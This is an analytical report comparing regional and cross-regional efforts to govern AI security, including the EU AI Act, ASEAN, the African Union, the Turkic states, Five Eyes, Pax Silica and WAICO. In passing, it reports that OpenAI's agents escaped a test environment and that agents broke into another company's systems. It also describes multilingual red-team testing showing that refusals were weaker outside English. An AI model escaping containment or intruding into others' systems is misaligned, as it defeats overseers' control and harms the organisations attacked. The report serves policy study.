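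Only two of the four forums, ASEAN and the African Union, are regional in any useful sense. The G20 includes countries from every inhabited continent, and APEC spans the Pacific. The study doesn't compare ASEAN's or the African Union's results with those of any universal body.

A later article by the lead researcher further weakens the claim in the heading. *Beyond the AI arms race* (Turobov, 2026) adds documents from the UN, the OECD, the World Trade Organization and NATO, for a total of 1,041, and finds that all these bodies have similar priorities. If the UN has the same priorities as ASEAN, then ASEAN hasn't outperformed it on priorities, which are the only thing the research measures.

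Turobov's newer argument is about security. Capable AI systems can now run on ordinary computers, so small groups can threaten harm that once required a state. Turobov thinks many institutions should respond, so that if politics blocks one, the others can carry on. This is persuasive for sharing warnings and catching criminals, which local police forces have to do anyway, but less so for keeping dangerous models away from attackers, because they can get the models through any one country with weak controls.

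### The European Union's AI Act

The EU has gone much further than any other regional body. Its AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, covers products from recruitment software to medical devices. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, the strictest of which apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

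Developers of such models must test them for dangerous abilities, including by attacking them as an adversary would. They must also reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties cover most AI security risks, though the Act exempts military uses. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice or in some other way.

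The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until a year later. Developers whose models were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The EU has postponed its rules for "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software, to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The delay doesn't affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

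#### Powers and first steps

Through its AI Office, the Commission can demand documents, access and evaluate a model, and order the developer to reduce a risk. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with annual sales of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) explains that the powers apply wherever the developer is based.

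The Commission can also remove a model from the market. On 11 September 2026, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a journalist asked whether the Act gave the Commission any means to respond. Its spokesman replied that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

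On 24 August, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models carry systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers. By early December, it had not announced a fine or a recall under its AI Act enforcement powers. An official told Tech Policy Press that the office wanted a "constructive dialogue" with developers (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

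#### Criticism from both sides

Some critics think the EU is too passive. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company blog post, as Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) reported. An association of small European technology firms said Europe had responded to the attack with silence. The attack came shortly before the Commission gained its new powers, so it wasn't a fair test of them. But the duty to report serious incidents had existed for almost a year, and it evidently didn't give officials the early warning Benifei wanted.

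The AI Office may be too small for its job. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By comparison, ABACC, which checks nuclear material in only two countries, can call on 98 inspectors. The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). National governments, which have to enforce other parts of the Act, are also behind. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had named their single contact point, which was due in August 2025.

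Turobov and colleagues make the opposite criticism, that the EU relies too much on strict law. They argue that the EU can do little to a foreign company except shut it out of the market, which would hurt European users as much as the company. They also point out that few countries copy European rules closely. In seven years, the EU judged the privacy laws of only 25 countries to be as protective as its own.

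If millions of Europeans rely on a model, that is a good reason to doubt that the Commission would recall it. It is a weaker reason to doubt that the Commission would fine the developer, because a fine leaves the service running. The EU also doesn't need other governments to copy the AI Act, because the Act applies directly to foreign developers that sell in Europe.

However, the Act may not cover a developer that keeps a powerful model for its own use, because most of the Act's duties apply only when a model is placed on the European market. This possible gap matters for loss-of-control risks. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, and the Commission declined to say which versions of the models were available in the EU.

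### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe has reused the Budapest Convention's approach for AI. In May 2024, it adopted a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which its 46 members had negotiated with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States and Japan. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, three of them from Council members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*.

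The EU ratified the AI convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Because the EU isn't a member of the Council, its ratification counts towards the five the convention needs but not towards the three that must come from members. By mid-June the convention had 21 signatories by the Council of Europe's count. Later that month, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* still listed no date for the convention's entry into force. This isn't unusually slow, since the Budapest Convention took about 28 months to collect five ratifications and the AI convention had been open for less than 22 months at that point.

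The convention will bind its members, but it will do little about the worst AI security risks. It requires members to assess the risks of AI and to consider banning uses that are incompatible with human rights. It has no special duties for frontier models and no international inspectors. Governments don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it excludes national defence altogether, so it won't prevent a military accident.

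Governments can also choose whether to apply the convention's rules to private companies directly or take "other appropriate measures" that serve the same purpose. The Dutch Treaty Database records that Ukraine chose the second option. The treaty thus allows functional equivalence, which lets in countries that could not accept identical rules but makes it hard to tell whether a member is doing enough.

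The AI convention may also attract fewer countries than the Budapest Convention did. When a country joins the Budapest Convention, its police can ask 81 other countries to preserve evidence. The AI convention mainly obliges governments to restrain themselves and offers no comparable benefit. A duty to warn other members about dangerous AI incidents would have given countries a more practical reason to join.

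### ASEAN's voluntary approach

ASEAN's members cooperate on AI despite having little in common. *AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025) drew on six public discussions with more than 30 speakers from across the region. Singapore came 11th in a world ranking of responsible AI policy, while Laos and Myanmar, which is in a civil war, were in the bottom 15%. Vietnam's government sees data protection as a matter of national security, whereas the main worry in the Philippines is that AI will take outsourcing jobs.

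Chua and colleagues say this diversity can cause deadlock but also lets members learn from each other's experiments. In 2024, ASEAN published a guide to AI governance and ethics, and Singapore leads ASEAN's working group on the subject. Brunei, which had no guide of its own, then set up a working group that borrowed heavily from the ASEAN guide and produced a draft within three months. This benefit of regional work doesn't seem to depend on a shared culture, since Brunei needed a model text and a small amount of staff time.

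ASEAN added a guide to generative AI in January 2025 that covers six risks, including misinformation, privacy breaches and faked videos. But as of mid-2025, ASEAN's policies did not address AI agents or systems that might match the full range of human abilities. Chua and colleagues describe frontier AI as a "blind spot" for the region and note that safety tends to be overlooked in wider programmes on the digital economy.

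#### Were the guides quick to write?

ASEAN's guidance on AI ethics is a useful test of premise two because it can be compared with a global text of similar strictness. ASEAN's ministers promised the guidance in January 2021 and published it three years later. UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, took about a year less. It decided in November 2019 to write its own voluntary recommendation on AI ethics, and 193 states adopted it in November 2021.

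The comparison shows that a regional organisation isn't necessarily faster, even when it asks its members for no binding commitments. But one pair of documents can't settle the question, and ASEAN did beat its own 2025 deadline.

#### The argument for voluntary rules

Defenders of voluntary rules say critics define enforcement too narrowly. Turobov and colleagues argue that a country without trained staff can't carry out complex safety checks, however strict the law. If a regional body supplies training along with its guidance, members may comply better than they would with a strict law that isn't enforced. Companies also want skilled workers and predictable rules, so the researchers don't expect countries to compete by having the weakest rules.

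The point about training is sound, since Chua and colleagues found that several ASEAN members lack specialists, good data and basic cybersecurity. But Turobov and colleagues give no figures on how many companies follow the guides, and their evidence against a race to the bottom is mostly forums' statements about their own good intentions. Training also helps only those who want to comply, and a developer in a hurry to release a dangerous model can ignore a voluntary guide without penalty.

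#### What ASEAN might do next

Malaysia used its year as ASEAN's chair in 2025 to promote an AI safety network, which would support research, encourage safe use and bring national rules closer together. Chua and colleagues want the region's stronger countries, such as Singapore, to do the research and share the results with the rest. This approach suits evaluations, which are a best-shot good. It is also realistic, given that Chua and colleagues report a budget of about $37 million for Singapore's centre for this work, not far below the €46.5 million for the EU's AI Office.

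They consider catastrophic risk less urgent for most Southeast Asian governments, which have more basic problems to solve, and propose that an ASEAN task force handle it on the governments' behalf. Nearly 70% of participants in a survey run alongside the discussions also wanted governments to focus on social harms rather than catastrophic ones. The audience for a series of online talks may not be representative, but this preference is understandable in a country still building its electricity grid.

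The task force would watch for new dangers, plan for emergencies and prepare a common position for global talks. Chua and colleagues suggest that willing members could go ahead without the others to avoid deadlock. That would probably speed things up, but it would turn the regional body into a small coalition. ASEAN could also link the Western network of safety institutes with their Chinese and Indian counterparts, which had little contact with one another in 2025. A region can do that without having a frontier developer, as long as it has good relations with all sides.

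The Digital Economy Framework Agreement is ASEAN's best chance of a binding text. Negotiations began in 2023, and ministers announced in October 2025 that they had settled most of the content. But its AI provisions concern economic integration and cooperation between regulators. The agreement does not appear to be intended to make developers test dangerous models before selling them in the region, though a trade agreement could in principle require this.

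### The African Union's continental strategy

In 2019, African ministers called for a group of experts to develop a common approach to AI. The African Union adopted its Continental AI Strategy in 2024. The strategy isn't binding and is mainly about development. Its goals are to use AI to improve farming, health and education, and to give Africans more ownership of the data and technology involved.

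The African Union fears that foreign companies will take data from Africa, use it to build AI systems elsewhere and sell those systems back to Africans. Turobov and colleagues defend the Union's demand for control over data as a rational response to markets in which the leading firms take nearly everything. They also approve of how it sets goals beyond its present means and uses them to attract partners. The Union has asked the EU for a training programme for African regulators and worked with UNESCO on AI training for the media.

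Security is a small part of this work. The African Union has called for an assessment of how AI affects peace and security in Africa, and it has promoted AI as a tool for detecting cyberattacks early. Neither step regulates dangerous models. African governments have few frontier developers to regulate, so they may reasonably see more danger in being left out of AI than in building it too fast.

Relying on outside money is in tension with the aim of independence but doesn't rule it out. The United States helped train ABACC's inspectors, yet Argentina and Brazil still control the agency. A greater worry is that governments may not act on the strategy. They took almost nine years to bring the Malabo Convention into force, even though that treaty, unlike the strategy, created legal duties.

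The African Union might have more influence over global rules than over its own members. It has asked for global AI governance to reflect the views of poorer countries, and 54 of its 55 members belong to the UN, where they have more than a quarter of the votes in the General Assembly. Cost is one obstacle to using those votes well. According to an African Union document, most meetings take place in rich countries' cities and are expensive to reach. A shared delegation of technical experts would help more than another statement of principles.

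### Latin America's declarations

Most Latin American governments work in Spanish, and Brazilians can read it fairly well. If a common language made binding agreement much easier, Latin America should be well ahead of Southeast Asia.

The region has produced declarations but no common rules. Governments meeting in Santiago in October 2023 promised to promote ethical AI and set up a working group to plan a regional council. UNESCO and CAF, a regional development bank, helped organise the meeting. Further meetings in Cartagena and Montevideo in 2024 produced another declaration and a work plan. None of these texts requires companies to test models or governments to report incidents.

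National policies have meanwhile diverged. Peru passed a short law to promote AI in 2023. Brazil's Senate approved a much more detailed bill in December 2024, with rules that depend on how risky a system is. Argentina's president has promised not to regulate in advance. The countries' politics and economic aims differ, and a common language doesn't remove those differences.

Turobov and colleagues see more coordination than this. They cite an APEC report that seven countries had adopted or were preparing national AI strategies, and describe the seven as Latin American APEC members with "aligned approaches". But APEC's only Latin American members are Chile, Mexico and Peru. Seven governments can also each write a strategy without coordinating.

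Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay took part in negotiating the Council of Europe's convention, and Uruguay signed it in September 2025. The convention may therefore give these Latin American countries common legal duties before any agreement in their own region does.

#### Autonomous weapons

Latin American countries have been more united on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a person making the decision. In February 2023, more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean states met in Costa Rica and endorsed the Belén Communiqué. It calls for urgent negotiations on a binding global treaty to ban some of these weapons and regulate others.

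The group included English-speaking Caribbean states, so its unity doesn't come from a common language. Few members are likely to build advanced autonomous weapons, but all could be harmed by them. That makes agreement easy, but it also limits what the agreement can achieve unless the countries that build such weapons join.

The region could go further on its own, without waiting for a global ban, by adopting a treaty modelled on the Treaty of Tlatelolco that forbids the most dangerous autonomous weapons there. The treaty would not constrain the United States, Russia or China, but it could stop two neighbours from starting an expensive arms race, and it would give negotiators elsewhere a tested definition of what to ban.

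### How the rules compare

| | Binding? | Covers frontier models? | Who can test or inspect? | Who pays? | Enforced so far? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, with special duties | The AI Office | The EU, and developers for their own compliance | Requests for information, no announced fine or recall |
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, on members once in force | Only as part of AI in general | No international inspectors | Member governments | Not in force in mid-2026 |
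| ASEAN guides and safety network | No | Generative AI, but not agents as of mid-2025 | Nobody at regional level | Members and partners such as Japan | No |
| ASEAN digital economy agreement | Intended to be | No known special duties | No known inspectors | Member governments | Not yet |
| African Union strategy | No | No special duties | Nobody | Members and partners such as the EU and UNESCO | No |
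| Latin American AI declarations | No | No special duties | Nobody | Governments, UNESCO and CAF | No |
| Belén Communiqué | No, but it asks for a treaty | Only where weapons use them | Nobody | Participating governments | No |

Cultural ties don't explain which regions have strict rules. The EU has 24 official languages, yet it has the only regional law that lets an official examine a frontier model. The countries of Spanish-speaking Latin America share a language but have no similar law. Europe's advantage is its common institutions and large single market, which its governments built over decades for reasons unrelated to AI.

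The strict law was also slow. More than five years passed between the Commission proposing it and being able to enforce its duties for frontier models. In that time, developers went from chatbots that could barely write a working program to agents that broke into another company's systems. A similarly strict ASEAN or African Union law would probably take even longer, because neither organisation has comparable institutions.

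Other regions could require developers to hand over the safety tests they already prepare for the EU. This would cost little and would not require a large staff of engineers. Developers might refuse a small country acting alone, but they would find it harder to justify to eleven Southeast Asian governments at once why their people should be told less about a model's dangers than Europeans are.

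## AI groupings built on culture and AI groupings built on interest

ASEAN and the EU each draw their members from one region, but governments can also choose AI partners from anywhere, and their choices give some evidence of what they look for. A few groupings are based on a common language or heritage. Others bring together governments that share little except a supply chain, a rival or a concern about frontier models.

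### The Turkic summit on AI

The Organization of Turkic States (OTS) is the clearest example of a grouping built on culture. Most people in its five member countries, Türkiye, Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, speak Turkic languages. On 15 May 2026 their presidents held a summit on "Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development" in the historic city of Turkistan in southern Kazakhstan. They also visited the tomb of the Sufi poet Khoja Ahmed Yasawi and saw fragments of the Kyrgyz epic *Manas*, according to The Astana Times' *Tokayev Urges Greater Turkic Cooperation as Global Uncertainty Grows*.

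Speakers presented the Turkic states' shared heritage as an advantage in technology. Sultan Raev is secretary-general of TURKSOY, the Turkic states' joint cultural organisation. TURKSOY's *Informal Summit of the Organization of Turkic States held in Turkistan* (2026) quotes him as saying that these states would develop technology through "shared culture, shared language, shared memory", which he called their greatest strength.

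The shared language is a family of languages. Turks and Azerbaijanis can understand much of each other's speech, but Turks and Kazakhs usually can't, and some members use the Latin alphabet while others use Cyrillic. In a speech that Türkiye's Directorate of Communications published as *We will further the coordination and cooperation in cybersecurity*, President Erdoğan called for wider use of a common Turkic alphabet and for support for AI language models. The leaders' joint text, the Turkistan Declaration, also backs a Turkic language model, partly to improve communication among speakers of the different languages. AI is therefore meant partly to help create the common language that the speeches treated as already existing.

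The declaration makes AI and digital development strategic priorities. It supports joint work on data centres, high-performance computing, AI education and electronic permits for lorries. The OTS's secretary-general says in *Turkic leaders drive their alliance towards an 'influential geopolitical power centre'* (Khassenkhanova, Brkic and Barabas, 2026) that the members agreed to cooperate in at least 58 areas. Each country keeps its own AI policy, and the declaration simply welcomes several of these policies, including Azerbaijan's strategy for 2025–2028, according to The Caspian Post's *OTS Hails Azerbaijan's Adoption of AI Strategy for 2025–2028*.

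Security takes up a small part of the declaration. The leaders called for coordinated action on ethical governance, cybersecurity and data protection, according to Report's *OTS leaders call for development of human-centered and ethical AI* (2026). They also welcomed Kazakhstan's proposal for a Cybersecurity Council and asked national agencies to work out with the OTS Secretariat how it might operate. The declaration is not known to require anyone to test AI models or report incidents involving them.

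#### Sharing unknown flaws

Kazakhstan's plan for the council is more ambitious than the declaration. The Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Initiates the Establishment of an OTS Cybersecurity Council* proposes an instant exchange of information on "zero-day" flaws, which the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Such a flaw is as useful to a spy as to a defender. In the earlier example of two countries sharing such warnings, each had to be more than 60% sure that its partner wouldn't misuse them.

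Military alliances also affect that estimate. Türkiye belongs to NATO, while Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan belong to the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a military alliance led by Russia. Before reporting a valuable flaw, a Turkish official would have to consider whether the information might reach Russia.

Kazakhstan doesn't want the OTS to become a security bloc. President Tokayev told the summit that it was "not a geopolitical project and not a military organization", and that claims to the contrary were meant to create division. But Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, told the same meeting that the Turkic world must become "one of the influential geopolitical power centers of the 21st century", and Erdoğan spoke of strengthening defence. The leaders had met the previous October under the theme "Regional Peace and Security" (Organization of Turkic States, 2025). Kazakhstan has long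 borders with both Russia and China, which give it good reason for caution despite its cultural ties to the other Turkic states.

#### Progress since May

The security plans have produced few visible results so far. Kazakhstan and Türkiye have signed a memorandum on sharing incident data, protecting critical infrastructure and holding joint cyber exercises, but it covers only two of the five members. Kazakhstan has sent its partners a written concept for the council. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the council had started work.

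The foreign ministers signed a decision to strengthen the OTS Secretariat, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Informal Meeting of the OTS Council of Foreign Ministers Held in Turkistan* (2026). This may matter more than the grander proposals, since Gray found that weak staff are a major reason regional organisations become zombies. Ludovika University of Public Service's *The Result of Turkistan Summit*, a friendly assessment from a Hungarian centre for Turkic studies, also expects this reform to have the greatest impact, but warns that the organisation's credibility now depends on delivering what it has promised.

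### The Five Eyes

The Five Eyes is an alliance of English-speaking countries that are far apart geographically. It grew out of British and American code-breaking in the Second World War, and its members share intelligence that they withhold from almost everyone else. It is the best existing example of governments trusting culturally close partners with secrets.

In June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies issued a joint call to action on frontier AI. They warned that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated "in months, not years" (Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026). NCSC NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* recommends that organisations assess their risks, get basic security right, give their security staff authority and resources, and keep up with new guidance. These recommendations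 are for the possible victims of attacks and place no duty on AI developers.

In April 2024, agencies from all five countries in the alliance also published more technical guidance on how to deploy AI systems securely, including how to protect a model's weights from theft. But governments don't need a common language to write such advice. Five months earlier, Britain and the United States had published guidelines on building secure AI systems together with agencies from sixteen other countries, including Chile, Japan, Nigeria and Poland.

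The five governments presumably share more about AI in private, so the public record understates their cooperation. But a common language explains only part of their trust. Common enemies and eighty years of practice seem at least as important. Ireland is English-speaking but isn't a member, and when New Zealand refused port visits in the mid-1980s by ships that might carry nuclear weapons, the United States cut back the intelligence it provided.

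### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is built on shared interests, mainly secure supplies of the chips, minerals and energy that AI needs. The United States launched it in December 2025 with Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026. They include the EU, for which the European Commission signed in June, according to its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

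"Security" here mostly means that nobody can cut off the supply. It overlaps with AI security risk where the aim is to keep sensitive technology from thieves and hostile governments. In the founding text, according to a copy published by the Government of Lithuania, signatories "understand the importance of cooperation" in enforcing their own protective policies, but this wording doesn't commit them to any particular step.

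On 15 November 2026 the seven founders, together with India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration. It proposes five working groups, including one on technology security and resilience. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found little certainty about the wider initiative's funding. In March the US State Department announced that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, but public records didn't establish how much Congress had approved or the department had spent.

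The department's most concrete plan is the Silicon Highway, a cargo-checking system that would begin in Panama. It would verify shipments cryptographically and use AI to pick out risky ones for inspection. This might help customs officers catch smuggled chips, which would make limits on computing power easier to enforce. The department described a commitment of up to $50 million, but the public grant listing showed total programme funding of zero. In mid-November, Bureaucracy Times could not confirm that anyone had won the contract.

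Qatar and the Emirates, which were on opposite sides of the Gulf blockade, have now signed the same declaration as Israel and Japan, presumably because all four want a secure place in the American technology supply chain.

*San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories "an exclusive small circle" that is blockading the AI supply chain. Pax Silica is hardly exclusive, since it grew from seven signatories to 25 in eight months. But it does aim to make its members less dependent on China, and an arrangement that treats China as the problem is unlikely to influence how Chinese developers test their models.

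### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

China has founded its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Ten of them are African and twelve are Asian, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026), and the rest include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela. By November, China had ratified the agreement and its foreign ministry counted 38 founding members, according to Mchunu's *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

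The agreement aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). WAICO has no known power to inspect a developer or restrict a model. The Chinese ministry says it will concentrate on practical cooperation and on building skills in poorer countries. That matches what many of those countries asked for at the UN, and it gives China influence over how they use AI. These interests explain the membership well enough without any cultural tie.

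António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing. He later told the conference that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). WAICO gives poorer countries a seat, but neither it nor Pax Silica has brought the two leading AI powers together.

The two groupings also cut across regions. Indonesia and Laos helped to found WAICO, while Singapore, also an ASEAN member, helped to found Pax Silica. Neighbours can evidently share warnings about malicious software and still choose different great powers as partners on AI.

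### The Finnish and Norwegian appeal

Of these groupings, the one supporting the Finnish and Norwegian call for mandatory testing has the aims closest to AI security. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) notes that neither the United States nor China signed. Its total of 21 matches the official list only if the European Commission counts as a country.

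The appeal created no institution and gave its supporters no new powers. The later Paris pledge had the advantage of including AI companies, but it is too early to know whether the companies will do anything they weren't already doing.

### The network of AI institutes

The international network of AI safety and security institutes has less ambitious aims but has done more practical work. It began in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the EU. In December 2025 it dropped "safety" from its name and became a network for AI "measurement, evaluation and science".

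Its members test models together. In a 2025 exercise, they translated more than 6,000 prompts and tried them on two open models in ten languages, including Japanese, Swahili, Farsi and Telugu. They wanted to know whether a model that refuses to help with a crime in English would also refuse in other languages. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. A later exercise tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks.

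Cultural distance was an advantage in this work. IGCC observes that researchers have developed the science of testing AI models almost entirely in English. Attackers can write to a model in any language, so a group of only English-speaking institutes would have been worse than a mixed one at finding weaknesses in other languages.

The network can't make a developer hand over a model. The multilingual exercise used models that anyone could download, so it required little trust. For more sensitive work, governments have used smaller groups, as when the British and American institutes tested OpenAI's o1 together before its release.

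### Counting shared languages and borders

Counting pairs of countries is one way to measure how far membership follows culture or geography. Five members, for example, make ten pairs. The table shows how many pairs share an official or main language and how many share a land border. For the institutes, it covers the nine founding countries but not the EU.

| Grouping | Pairs | Same language | Land border |
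|---|---|---|---|
| Organization of Turkic States | 10 | 1, though all ten pairs have related languages | 4 |
| Five Eyes | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| San Francisco Declaration | 45 | 11 | 0 |
| Network of AI institutes | 36 | 16 | 1 |

Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan are the only OTS pair with a common official language, and that language is Russian. This doesn't fit well with a simple theory of language and trust, although speaking related languages may matter to people's identity even when they can't understand each other.

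Among both the institutes and the San Francisco signatories, English is the shared language in all but one of the common-language pairs in each group. This reflects the reach of the British Empire and the use of English in AI research, as well as any shared identity. Kenya, Singapore and Australia all use English officially or in practice, but few people would say they share a culture. Defence and trade ties with the United States would predict membership of both groups better than language does.

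Shared borders hardly matter in AI groupings other than the OTS. Governments that could choose their partners freely have mostly not chosen their neighbours, which suggests that a regional body rarely has the members that governments would pick to work with on AI.

### Ideas that travel in Spanish

Language may still influence which policies governments adopt. The text comparison that Singh reported placed Spain's national AI strategy close to those of Latin America as well as those of the EU. Such comparisons typically turn each document into numbers that represent its vocabulary or themes, then group the documents whose numbers are most alike.

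Ideas could plausibly travel between these countries. A Spanish official can read a Chilean or Mexican draft without a translator, and data protection regulators from Spain, Portugal and Latin America have met in a common network since 2003.

But Spain's and Latin America's strategies might be similar because both follow the EU. Brazil's AI bill, for example, sorts systems by risk much as the EU's AI Act does. International bodies such as UNESCO have also advised many of these governments. A better test would check whether Spain's strategy is closer to the Latin American ones than Italy's or France's is, and whether Mexico's is closer to Spain's than Brazil's is. The finding is suggestive evidence that ideas spread through language ties, but it can't establish how much language contributes.

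Ideas also spread without a common language. IGCC finds that South Korea's decrees on AI match California's law on some important points.

#### Copying a policy and sharing a secret

Copying another country's policy is a poor sign of trust. Anyone can read a published strategy, so a government that borrows from it loses nothing if the country that wrote it turns out to be dishonest. Sharing network warnings, by contrast, makes sense only if the partner is likely enough to be trustworthy.

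Governments with similar AI policies are not always security partners. Officials in China and the United States have proposed similar computing thresholds for extra scrutiny, yet both countries guard their best models from each other. Spain has a mutual defence commitment with the United States through NATO, even though the American AI strategy resembles no other country's. It has no such commitment with Mexico or Argentina, although a comparison of AI strategies would have suggested them as partners instead.

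### Which groupings have gone further on security

Of these groupings, the Five Eyes almost certainly share secrets most extensively, while the institutes have done the most joint model testing. The OTS has so far done less than either, but if members used its Cybersecurity Council as Kazakhstan proposes, the council would handle more sensitive information than the institutes' joint exercises do.

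The Five Eyes and the Organization of Turkic States (OTS) both have cultural ties, but they differ in much else. The Five Eyes countries face largely the same adversaries, have secure systems for exchanging secrets and include the United States, which has the most frontier AI developers. The OTS has members in rival military alliances and no frontier developer. Cultural ties seem to help most when governments already have the same security interests. Two cases are too few to establish this, and the Five Eyes also share a single language, a stronger tie than the OTS has, which could partly explain why cultural ties seem to help them more.

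A common interest in AI doesn't guarantee progress on security either, because members may not share an interest in making AI safe. Pax Silica and WAICO both have more members than the OTS and a great power behind them, but Pax Silica concentrates on supply chains and WAICO on development. Neither has limited what a developer may release.

Most of these efforts are too young to judge. In early December 2026, the OTS's AI programme was less than seven months old, WAICO less than five, and the San Francisco Declaration only three weeks. Argentina and Brazil took fourteen years to get from their first nuclear agreement to a complete inspection system, so a lack of results so far doesn't mean any of these groupings will fail.

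There is already slight evidence against the idea that culture makes security agreements quick. The five Turkic governments had a written plan for their council in May but had not announced an agreement on it by December. The United States and China confirmed their incident channel in less than a week, though they also left most of the details open.

Kazakhstan may be a better test. Within about four months of hosting the Turkic summit, it helped found the Chinese-led organisation and signed the Finnish appeal. If it starts exchanging details of zero-day flaws with its Turkic partners before anyone else, that will be evidence for premise three, but if it turns first to whichever government has the best information, interest will be the better explanation.
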